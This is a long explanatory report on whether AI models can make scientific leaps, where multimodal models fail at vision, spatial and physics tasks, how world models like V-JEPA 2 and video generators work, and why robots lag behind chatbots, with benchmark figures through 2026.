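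But it would need the assumptions. According to Zahavy, Einstein got the main one by imagining a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. From the inside, this feels exactly like gravity, so Einstein supposed that acceleration and gravity are the same. Zahavy attributes that step to a remembered bodily feeling, which language models don't have, and calls them "structurally incapable" of taking it. He suggests connecting them to simulated worlds in which they can act, so that a system could, for example, cut an elevator's cable and observe what happens.

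Zahavy splits the thought experiment into imagining an observation and then finding the best explanation for it. He says the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test the second step and require an abductive leap. The ARC Prize Foundation has since verified scores of about 98% on the first version of those puzzles. By Zahavy's standard, then, models can make some abductive leaps and lack only the imagined physical experience, which weakens the strongest form of the argument.

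Several replies dispute that even physics requires bodily experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes one by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by starting from special relativity and quantum theory and treating gravity as the effect of a particular kind of massless particle. This derivation needs no falling observer, although Feynman knew the result he was aiming for and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907.

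Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts. The older theory implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. They argue that Planck changed the assumptions because of this mathematical absurdity, without imagining any bodily experience. According to historians, however, Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements from Berlin, then looked for assumptions that would justify it, and the infinite energy played little part. The corrected account still supports Balani and Panda against Zahavy, since no bodily feeling was involved. But data played a larger role than they allow, so Planck's discovery seems more achievable for a machine that learns from data.

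They also think that something other than a body is missing. In their view, a system abandons a rule only when being wrong has physical consequences for it, and a model with fixed weights faces none. They cite tests in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal questions got harder, while the spread of its answers hardly changed, so it was no less certain when it was wrong. That is a weakness, but it doesn't rule out a larger model doing better, and reinforcement learning does penalise errors during training.

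Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, offers one counterexample to Zahavy's claim that abduction requires a body. Physicists who study gravitational waves and astronomers who map dark matter use the same mathematical structure under different names. When Farmer gave a model a diagram from one field, it proposed that the structure was equivalent to one from the other, then checked the idea. He thinks a good diagram can fill the role Zahavy assigns to the body, because it makes a hidden relationship visible. He acknowledges that one case cannot show how often this happens, and he proposes a test with blinded runs and deliberately misleading examples. Because the model was multimodal, the case is stronger evidence about whether a system needs a body than about whether text alone is enough.

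Farmer also notes that if Zahavy only means that human science grew out of bodily experience, nobody needs to disagree. People with bodies wrote the text and drew the diagrams. Balani and Panda summarise a related argument by Luciano Floridi and colleagues that language models may not need to ground their symbols, because people have already done so. This argument works better for established concepts than for concepts nobody has formed yet, which are Zahavy's concern.

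Better tests may narrow the disagreement. InAbHyD, a 2025 benchmark by Sun and Saparov, has models propose the simplest hypothesis that explains some facts about an invented world. Balani and Panda report that models did reasonably well in simple worlds and much worse in complex ones, even after extra training. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model gives the standard answer when the evidence has ruled it out. It also cites a reply by Gangloff, who argues that the "jump" is several abilities that need separate tests.

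If imagining physical scenes does turn out to matter, language models might be able to do it with a tool. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes that a model render a scene in the middle of its reasoning, much as it now runs a program or searches the web. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that language models are already a special case of world models, with a continuous path from one to the other. Both are proposals, but on either view the missing ability could be added by extending present systems rather than starting again.

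### Do the 2026 mathematics results answer Zahavy?

The fluid-flow proof mentioned earlier, which OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, is an internal OpenAI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof shows that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, which mathematicians had wondered about for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents took part and that the proof-checking program Lean accepted the result.

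OpenAI claimed more results in October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that at least 372 of the 4,000 problems attempted were solved, about 9%, and that 127 of those solutions were formally checked. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Experts had long assumed that this hypothesis, which concerns how fast computers can solve certain problems, was true.

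None of this directly refutes Zahavy. He expected AI to become good at proofs, and he limited his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences. The Navier–Stokes question also came with its equations and rules already fixed, so the model didn't have to invent a new theory of fluids.

The results do count against a broader version of his argument. Zahavy writes that mathematics also requires jumps, but in an abstract landscape instead of a physical one. To prove that a flow can break down, a mathematician has to come up with a candidate flow, which the equations don't supply. If finding it took a jump, then a machine without a body has made one. If the agents found it by a long search through known techniques, then search can replace jumps on at least one famous problem, which would weaken his argument just as much.

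Outsiders cannot yet tell which of these happened. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned little from it. They also say human researchers were already nearing a solution, so the main ideas may have been in the literature. For the October results, OpenAI published its agents' reasoning on only ten problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code still contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

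The proofs are also weak evidence about text alone, because OpenAI's public models train on images and its internal model probably did too. A more direct test of Zahavy's claim would be to train a model only on material from before 1907 and see whether it proposes that gravity and acceleration are the same. A success would be hard to dismiss, but a failure could reflect a lack of training data, because the surviving text from that period is a small fraction of what current models train on.

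Even if Zahavy is right about physics, the limit he describes might not prevent AGI. Most definitions of AGI compare a system with ordinary people or professionals, and very few people have founded a new branch of physics. An inability to make such leaps would matter more to forecasters who expect AI to invent its own successors. But inventing AI systems is a problem in computer science, where ideas can be tested by running programs, and Zahavy explicitly does not claim that it requires simulating the physical world.

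## What do models still get wrong when they look at images and video?

Most leading models now train on images as well as text, so their visual mistakes help show whether they can learn from images what text leaves out. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 8.9% on a test of reading analog clocks, though it can complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.

### How a picture reaches a language model

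A language model processes vectors, which are lists of numbers, one for each token. Developers therefore have to turn a picture into vectors of the same kind. In a standard design, a program shrinks the picture and cuts it into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives

$$\left(\frac{224}{16}\right)^2 = 196 \text{ patches}$$

and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A neural network called a vision encoder turns every patch into a vector, marks where in the picture it was, and combines information across patches, so that the vector for a bit of fur can reflect that it belongs to a cat's ear. A small connecting network then converts these vectors into the language model's format, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question.

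Models can lose visual detail at several points. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750 leaves one sixteenth of the pixels. The encoder may also lose spatial layout, because developers often train it to match pictures with captions, and "two dogs on a beach" is a correct caption whichever dog is on the left. Many encoders process the picture without the question, so they cannot select the details relevant to it. Even if the encoder preserves the necessary detail, the language model may fail to use it. Some newer systems partly work around these problems by cropping and enlarging the picture while they reason, as OpenAI's o3 did in April 2025.

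### Overlapping circles and clock hands

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, gave models drawings and tasks that require almost no knowledge, such as counting how many times two lines cross or naming the circled letter in a word. Four leading models averaged 58% over seven such tasks, where guessing would give 24%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.8%. The paper's human score of 100% is assumed rather than measured. Most models did much better when the shapes were further apart. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

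In at least some of these models, the vision encoder keeps the geometry but the language model fails to turn it into a correct answer, so "blind" is the wrong word for them. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that test whether a network's internal vectors contain a given piece of information. In two small open models, probes on the encoder's output solved two of the tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy.

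Clocks are harder because a model has to find the hands, tell them apart and combine their angles. ClockBench contains 180 clock designs and 720 questions. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that when the benchmark appeared in 2025, people read about 89% of the clocks correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. People's median error was three minutes, while the models' ranged from about one to three hours. Random guessing on a 12-hour dial would give a median error of three hours.

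By March 2026 the top score was 50.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is rapid progress, but the two leaderboards are not quite comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's score had also changed, to 18.9%. More reasoning again doesn't seem to help. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, while the version trained to reason at length scored 14.4%.

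Developers could train models to read clocks well, but the skill may not transfer to unfamiliar designs or other instruments. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which training on 5,000 artificial clock pictures helped with familiar designs but not with distorted dials or thinner hands. The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the label, but often fail when the tip stops short, as an hour hand usually does. If that is the cause, models will make the same errors on speedometers and pressure gauges. A worker who can read a clock can learn to read a pressure gauge with a minute's explanation, so an AI system that needs new training for each instrument would be a poor substitute.

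### Finding the way round a room

A model has to combine many partial views into one layout to answer questions about a room it has seen on video. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 such questions based on 288 videos of real interiors. Some are about layout, such as which way to turn on a route. Others require an estimate in metres or centimetres and can earn partial credit. The scoring program checks each estimate against ten tolerances from 5% to 50%, so an estimate that is 12% off passes eight of them and scores 0.8.

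People averaged 79%, 33 points above the best model. The gap was small on measurements, which people are also bad at, and very large on layout, where people scored 94% to 100%. Yang and colleagues reviewed 163 wrong answers from the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with its explanations, and attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning rather than to misreading the picture or the question. In one video, the camera swings right from a bed to a window. The model answered that a person walking from the door to the bed should turn right to face the window, but that person would have to turn left. Writing out the reasoning step by step did not improve scores on average, but having the model first draw a rough map of the room improved its distance answers.

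Later general models improved slowly. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.7% and a chat version of GPT-5 at 49.1%, compared with 45.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 beat people at estimating the sizes of objects and rooms but still did worse at imagining another viewpoint. *SpatialBench* (2025) found a similar pattern with different questions, on which 33 people scored 96.4%. Models could describe a scene and simple relations within it, but fell far behind when they had to combine several relations.

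Specialized training raises scores much faster. In November 2025 a group that included several of VSI-Bench's creators released Cambrian-S, a fairly small model trained on hundreds of thousands of spatial questions, which scored 67.5% on the benchmark. Much of the original gap therefore came from developers' choice of training data. The group also found that Cambrian-S did poorly at keeping track of objects through videos lasting hours, a task that has more to do with memory than with sight.

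### Learning from a lecture

*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) lists learning from video among the things AI still does badly. The index bases this on Video-MMMU, a set of 300 educational videos of about eight minutes each, with questions that range from picking out details to applying the lesson to a new case. The index reports that people score 74.4% and the best model scores 66%.

That finding was already out of date when the index came out. Its chart includes no leading commercial model newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. OpenAI reported 84.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. These are the companies' own figures, but they are far enough above 74.4% to say that the overall gap has closed.

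A high score may still come from knowledge a model had before it saw the video, so Video-MMMU also measures how much a test-taker improves after watching. On that measure, people scored 33.1 and GPT-4o, the best of the models in the index, scored 15.6. About a third of the models did worse after watching. The published totals don't show whether newer models learn more from the video, which is a better question than whether they pass.

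### Possible and impossible events

Babies look longer at events that break basic physical rules, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. Psychologists use this to test what babies understand about the physical world, a method called violation of expectation. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for AI. Its videos, made with a game engine, test whether models expect objects to continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and not pass through each other.

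Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is partly hidden from view. If a brick is in the way, the ball should bounce off it, and rolling straight on is impossible because the ball would have to pass through the brick. Without the brick, rolling straight on is normal and a sudden change of direction is impossible. Each movement is therefore possible in one version and impossible in another, so a model cannot succeed by learning that one movement looks odd.

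Bordes and colleagues used a new version of the IntPhys test to measure whether models can tell if a video is plausible. Multimodal language models answered directly. For models that predict video and cannot answer questions, the researchers used prediction error as a measure of surprise. People were right 96.4% of the time, and guessing gives 50%. The best model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% in the best of several runs. An earlier version of V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on the original test, which had simpler scenes, but only 53.8% on the new one.

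Researchers have since used probes to look for physical knowledge inside such models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2, with video generators scoring about as well as models built for analysis. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a scene as correct only if both possible videos get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. The best probe got 73.9% of scenes right, compared with one in six expected from random scores. However, the probes learned from labelled examples, so their success shows that the models contain the information but not that they use it. The result also varied a lot with the type of probe.

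Prediction error may be a poor measure of surprise. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026), a preprint from two Bulgarian schools, describes a simple check using animations of a falling ball. The ball either stopped at a certain height or kept falling, above a solid platform or above a hole. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, even when there was a platform to stop it. The error followed the ball's movement, not whether the event was possible. This weakens both the low scores on IntPhys 2 as evidence of ignorance and the high scores on the original test as evidence of knowledge.

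| Test | People | Best model at first | Later score | Has the gap closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple drawings | 100% (assumed) | 77.8% (2024) | None comparable | Unclear |
| ClockBench | About 90% | 13.3% (2025) | 50.6% (March 2026) | Less than half closed... |
| VSI-Bench | 79% | 45.4% (2024) | 67.5% (Nov 2025), with special training | Partly |
| Video-MMMU | 74.4% | 65.8% (2024 model) | 87.6% (Nov 2025), Google's figure | Yes |
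| IntPhys 2 | 96.4% | 57.5% (2025) | Only probe results | Unclear |

Several stronger models have come out since March 2026, so the gaps that remain in the table may be smaller by now.

### Two designs for a world model

A world model lets a system predict what an action will change before taking it. Engineers build world models from video in two main ways.

One way is to predict the picture itself. Most video generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real clips and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new clip that fits a written description or an opening frame. Interactive simulators work similarly but produce the video as the user goes along, responding to each key press.

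Yann LeCun thinks predicting every pixel wastes most of the effort. When wind blows through a tree, for example, it is impossible and unnecessary to predict how every leaf will move. In his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network predicts an abstract description of what comes next, which can leave out details such as the leaves. *IntPhys* (2018) provided early support for the idea, finding that a system that predicted the outlines of objects judged physical events better than one that predicted pixels. The risk is that the description also leaves out something important, such as the gap between a cup and the edge of a table.

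### How V-JEPA 2 learned to plan

Meta released V-JEPA 2, the best-known model of this type, in June 2025, when LeCun still worked there. Its first stage of training used more than a million hours of internet video. A program hid large parts of each clip, an encoder $E$ turned the visible parts into vectors, and a predictor $P$ guessed the vectors of the hidden parts. Training reduced the difference

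$$\lVert P(E(\text{visible parts})) - \bar{E}(\text{hidden parts}) \rVert_1$$

where $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that processes the whole clip and changes more slowly. The slow copy matters because the network could otherwise cheat: an encoder that gave the same vector for every video would make prediction perfect and useless.

This stage involves no actions. In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The recordings included the arm's movements but no rewards or task descriptions. The predictor learned to predict the encoder's vectors after a given movement.

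To direct the arm, the researchers gave the system a photograph of the desired result. The system encoded the photograph and the current camera view, generated many possible sequences of movements, and predicted the result of each. It chose the sequence whose predicted result was closest to the goal, carried out the first movement, and planned again from the new camera view. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that the team tested in the same way.

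The team tested the arm in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup in about 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. Given extra photographs of the intermediate steps, it moved a cup to a new place in about 80%. The team made few attempts per task and had to find a suitable camera position by hand. Still, planning with an abstract world model worked on real objects after very little robot training, which is the best evidence so far for LeCun's design.

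A model can plan well despite weak results on impossible events, because a planner only needs to rank possible movements. Hristov and colleagues found that incorrect actions did raise the prediction error in three other models that predict abstract descriptions. Changes of colour also raised it, which could cause problems in a room where the light changes.

### What video generators have learned

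*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the strongest case that training on video teaches physics. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, and examined more than 18,000 of the resulting videos. It could often outline objects, show which things float, or move a marker through a maze. Given ten attempts, it solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. The researchers compare this to how language models acquired general skills from predicting text. However, a language model rewrites the instructions before Veo 3 receives them, so it may have contributed to some solutions.

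Results from ten attempts and a few impressive videos could be partly luck. Stanford HAI reports that Veo 3 had the highest score in early 2026, 66.7%, on VBench-2.0, which scores videos partly on physics and common sense. A video can also look completely natural while showing the wrong outcome.

For *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures in which a tiny difference decides what happens next. For example, a box at the edge of a table is far enough on to stay in one picture, but just far enough off to fall in the other. Each of 11 video models continued both pictures, and got credit only if both videos ended correctly.

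The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got both pictures right in 18.3% of the pairs. Random guessing would give 25%, but a model that always shows the box falling would score zero, because it would get only one picture right in every pair. The low scores mean that the models mostly produced the same outcome for both pictures, or an unclear one.

Luo and colleagues then moved the objects in equal steps, and only one step crossed the tipping point. The video models changed their outcome about as often on the other steps as on that one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a multimodal language model that answered in words, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15% of the others. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the picture came close to the true tipping point. The physics was easy once the agent had measured the scene, since connecting its measurements to a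 physics program changed only 4 of 761 predictions.

When the instructions included the correct outcome, the best video model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. The model could usually draw the correct outcome once told what it was, but could not work it out itself. Most of the real-world pictures were edited or staged rather than taken from recorded events, but the models did even worse on the simulated scenes, where the correct outcome is certain.

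LeCun can fairly cite this as evidence against predicting pixels. But the multimodal language model did much better than any of the video generators, and he regards language models as a dead end. If sight were the missing ability and models could gain it by predicting video, the video generators should have done better than the language model.

### Good directions from a bad map

A year before their study of planetary orbits, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found similar shortcuts in networks that they trained, without a map, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks produced valid directions from a start to a destination nearly every time, which suggests that they had learned the street plan.

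The researchers checked this by reconstructing the map that the directions implied. The map contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets or in impossible directions. The researchers also forced the networks to take occasional detours, which a driver with an accurate mental map could handle by finding another route. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid journeys fell from almost 100% to about 67%.

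The networks had learned which turns usually follow others, and this worked until something unusual happened. A network trained on random wandering instead of sensible routes formed a much more accurate map, probably because it had seen far more of the possible turns. This supports the idea that variety of experience matters more than amount. It also suggests that developers could fix the problem without a new architecture by training on unusual situations, which a simulator can generate in any quantity.

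### Products and promises in late 2026

Google DeepMind has shown the most, with Genie 3, a simulator announced in August 2025 that turns a written description into a scene a user can move through at 24 frames a second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes, and things the user has left behind usually look the same if the user returns within about a minute. In February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3 for rehearsing rare events such as tornadoes. More broadly, Google hopes AI agents will learn general skills in worlds like these. The Flip Test gives reason to doubt this, because an agent that practises in a simulator where boxes fall at random will learn the wrong things about how objects behave at a table's edge.

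World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released Marble in November 2025. It produces three-dimensional scenes from text, photographs or video, which designers can export to other programs. The scenes stay consistent because Marble stores their geometry instead of regenerating it for every frame. They are mostly static, however, so a user can walk round a kitchen but not knock over a glass. Li calls the eventual aim "spatial intelligence", meaning that models would also predict how a world responds to actions.

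LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has made the biggest promises but has shown the least so far. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in March 2026 that it would start with fundamental research and would not have a product within months. The main published evidence for its approach still comes from Meta and university groups. Newer versions of V-JEPA are not clearly better at physics. Punzo and colleagues' probes recovered no more physical information from V-JEPA 2.1 than from the original.

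The errors in this section are better evidence that developers have neglected certain skills than that language models have reached a limit. That would change if somebody demonstrated a world model that handled ordinary physical situations better than a multimodal language model with a camera and some measuring software.

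## Why do robots lag behind chatbots, and must AGI include them?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large parts of the brain for both, so people don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is less than 100,000 years old by his estimate, and people do it slowly and with many mistakes, so it is easier for a machine to beat them at it.

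The age of a skill only roughly predicts how hard it is to automate. Machines learned to recognise faces, a very old skill, in the 2010s. They wrote badly until about 2020, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. Both skills became possible to automate once developers had enormous collections of examples. Nobody has a comparable collection of hand movements, which explains the gap between robots and chatbots at least as well as evolution does.

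### Slow trials and costly mistakes

A model learning to program can make thousands of attempts at once, and a computer checks them in seconds. A robot makes one attempt at a time, in real time, and someone then has to put back or replace the objects it used. As *X2Real* (2026) points out, even tests of finished robot systems stay small because laboratories have few robots and few rooms to test them in.

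Physical work also requires more reliability than chat. A person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, but a robot that breaks a plate can't undo the damage. Suppose a robot packs an item every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. At 99% reliability it makes about ten mistakes a shift, and at 99.9% it makes about one.

Proving that a robot is this reliable takes a long time. If it fails with probability $p$, its chance of succeeding $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

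$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

An engineer therefore needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be reasonably sure of 99% reliability, and about 3,000 to be as sure of 99.9%. At 90 seconds each, 3,000 attempts take 75 hours.

### From camera image to movement

Many of the leading robot systems are now vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the latest from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. The system is built on a small multimodal model of 4 billion weights, which has already learned from the web what objects such as spatulas look like. A second network of 860 million weights, called an action expert, turns the first network's internal vectors into movements.

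The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, some frames from the past few seconds, the current position of every joint, and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". It outputs the next 50 commands for the joints, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 to 25, and by then the model has planned the next second from newer pictures.

The action expert works much like the diffusion models that generate video. In training, a program mixes a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

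$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau\,a$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network learns to predict $a - \varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the movement. In use, it starts from noise and follows its own predictions for five steps. A simpler network that guessed the movement directly would tend to average its examples. If half the demonstrators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, the average would knock the cup over.

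Two other models help with longer jobs. One breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". The other, an image generator, draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the robot tries to make the scene match the picture. The pictures mattered most when Ai and colleagues asked the robot to reverse a familiar job. Their training data showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never back, and the model needed the generated pictures to move food from the microwave to the fridge.

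### Where the training data comes from

The most direct source of robot training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the pictures and joint positions. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg compares it to puppetry, because it takes skill and patience and each recording lasts only a few minutes.

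Simulation is much cheaper, and Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects, because grip depends on friction and on tiny changes in shape that are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Videos show people doing almost every manual job, but a flat picture doesn't show exactly where the fingers are in three dimensions. Goldberg does not expect computer vision to solve this problem in the foreseeable future.

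Video games have the advantage that a computer can record exactly which buttons a player pressed and what was on the screen. In 2022 OpenAI collected about 2,000 hours of Minecraft with the players' key presses, trained a network to infer key presses from the picture alone, and used it to label 70,000 hours of ordinary gameplay videos. After further training with reinforcement learning, a model trained on these videos could make diamond tools, which can take a good player over 20 minutes. In 2025 Nvidia's NitroGen project similarly trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, reading the button presses from the controller displays that some players show on screen.

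Game recordings can probably teach a system to navigate and pursue a goal. They contain no information about weight or friction, so they are unlikely to help it much with gripping objects. The D2E project of 2025 trained a model partly on games and reported 96.6% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, but models trained without game data do just as well on it.

### The data gap in years

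Goldberg estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation gives a similar number for text alone. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take about 114,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. The largest teleoperation dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken somewhat under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

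The calculation assumes that collection never speeds up, that a robot needs as many hours of data as a chatbot, and that an hour of reading is as useful for training as an hour of folding towels. Goldberg uses it to show the size of the problem, but he still expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually.

The first assumption failed quickly. According to The Robot Report, the start-up Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, on half a million hours of real-world data:

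$$\frac{500{,}000 \text{ hours}}{8{,}760 \text{ hours per year}} \approx 57 \text{ years}$$

Most of this data reportedly came from people wearing recording devices, so it doesn't fully meet Goldberg's requirement of video combined with robot motion commands. Large robot fleets are also recording data. Stanford HAI lists the Chinese company AgiBot as running about 100 teleoperated humanoids for up to 17 hours a day, which would produce at most 71 years of data annually.

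| Data | Hours | Years | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data of a large vision-language model, in Goldberg's estimate | 876 million | 100,000 | Text and images, as reading and viewing time |
| YouTube, in Goldberg's estimate | 307 million | 35,000 | Video without recorded actions |
| Waymo's driverless cars, to June 2026 | About 13.5 million | About 1,500 | Driving, assuming 20 miles an hour |
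| Generalist's GEN-1, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | Many manual tasks |
| Ambi Robotics, over four years | 193,000 | 22 | Package sorting |
| Largest teleoperation dataset, 2025 | 8,760 | 1 | Several manual tasks |

Generalist had announced 270,000 hours in November 2025, so it was adding about 63 years of data a year. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,600 years. If the total doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

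Robots may need far less data than that, because they can start from models already trained on text and pictures. V-JEPA 2, described in the previous section, controlled an arm after 62 hours of robot recordings, though only for simple movements. The variety of the data also seems to matter more than the number of hours. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random 20% did far less harm.

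Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on one narrow job, using conventional engineering wherever learned skills are still unreliable, and collecting data while the robots earn money. Ambi, a company he co-founded, has sorted more than 100 million packages this way. He therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on his estimate being exact.

### Do robots have scaling laws?

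If robot skill improved with more data as predictably as a language model's prediction error falls, investors would have good reason to pay for more data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims that it does. The company pre-trained models on different amounts of data, then gave each 5.6 hours of task-specific data, and found that more pre-training led to higher success rates on real robots. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that Generalist presented this as a proof of concept for scaling laws in robotics.

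Outsiders have not been able to check it as they rechecked the Chinchilla formula, but it has some independent support. In 2024 Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots and found that performance in new places roughly followed a power law in the number of different environments and objects seen in training. More demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. With data that four people collected in an afternoon, their robots reached about 90% success on each of two tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. But a power law for a task such as pouring water is little evidence that one model can learn thousands of jobs, as a general robot would have to.

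### Company demonstrations and independent tests

Physical Intelligence reports that its model π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In its most impressive result, the model folded a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. The operators were steering an awkward robot by remote control, so the result doesn't mean that the model folds as well as a person using their own hands.

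New tasks with many steps are harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that was asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer and, after a few false starts, did only part of the job. The robot did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the company could then train its instruction-giving model to coach the robot in the person's place. A search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't be certain which tasks are new.

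Other companies publish less detail. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Generalist's claim that GEN-1 succeeds more than 99% of the time on several tasks and works almost three times as fast as earlier models. Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that its first Gemini Robotics model succeeded in 79% of attempts on average across six long tasks, including packing a lunch box and folding an origami fox. The model had received extra training on those tasks.

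Scores are lower on independent tests. *BEHAVIOR-1K* simulates household jobs that survey respondents wanted robots to do. Stanford HAI reports that the best team in the 2025 competition fully completed 12.4% of tasks and met about 26% of the required objectives. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) compared several models after training each on 50 demonstrations per task. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 model scored 96.9% on LIBERO but only 41.4% on RoboCasa, which simulates many different kitchens, and 21.5% on RoboCasa's pick-and-place tasks.

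| System | Task and setting | Success | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 (2026) | Several repeated tasks, real robots | Over 99% | Generalist |
| π0.7 (2026) | Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot | 80% | Physical Intelligence |
| π0.7 (2026) | New tasks or task-robot combinations, real robots | 60% to 80% | Physical Intelligence |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | Six long tasks after special training, real robots | 79% | Google DeepMind |
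| π0.5 (2025) | LIBERO tabletop tasks, simulated | 96.9% | *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* |
| π0.5 (2025) | RoboCasa kitchen tasks, simulated | 41.4% | *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* |
| Best team of 2025 | BEHAVIOR-1K household tasks, simulated | 12.4% | Competition organisers |

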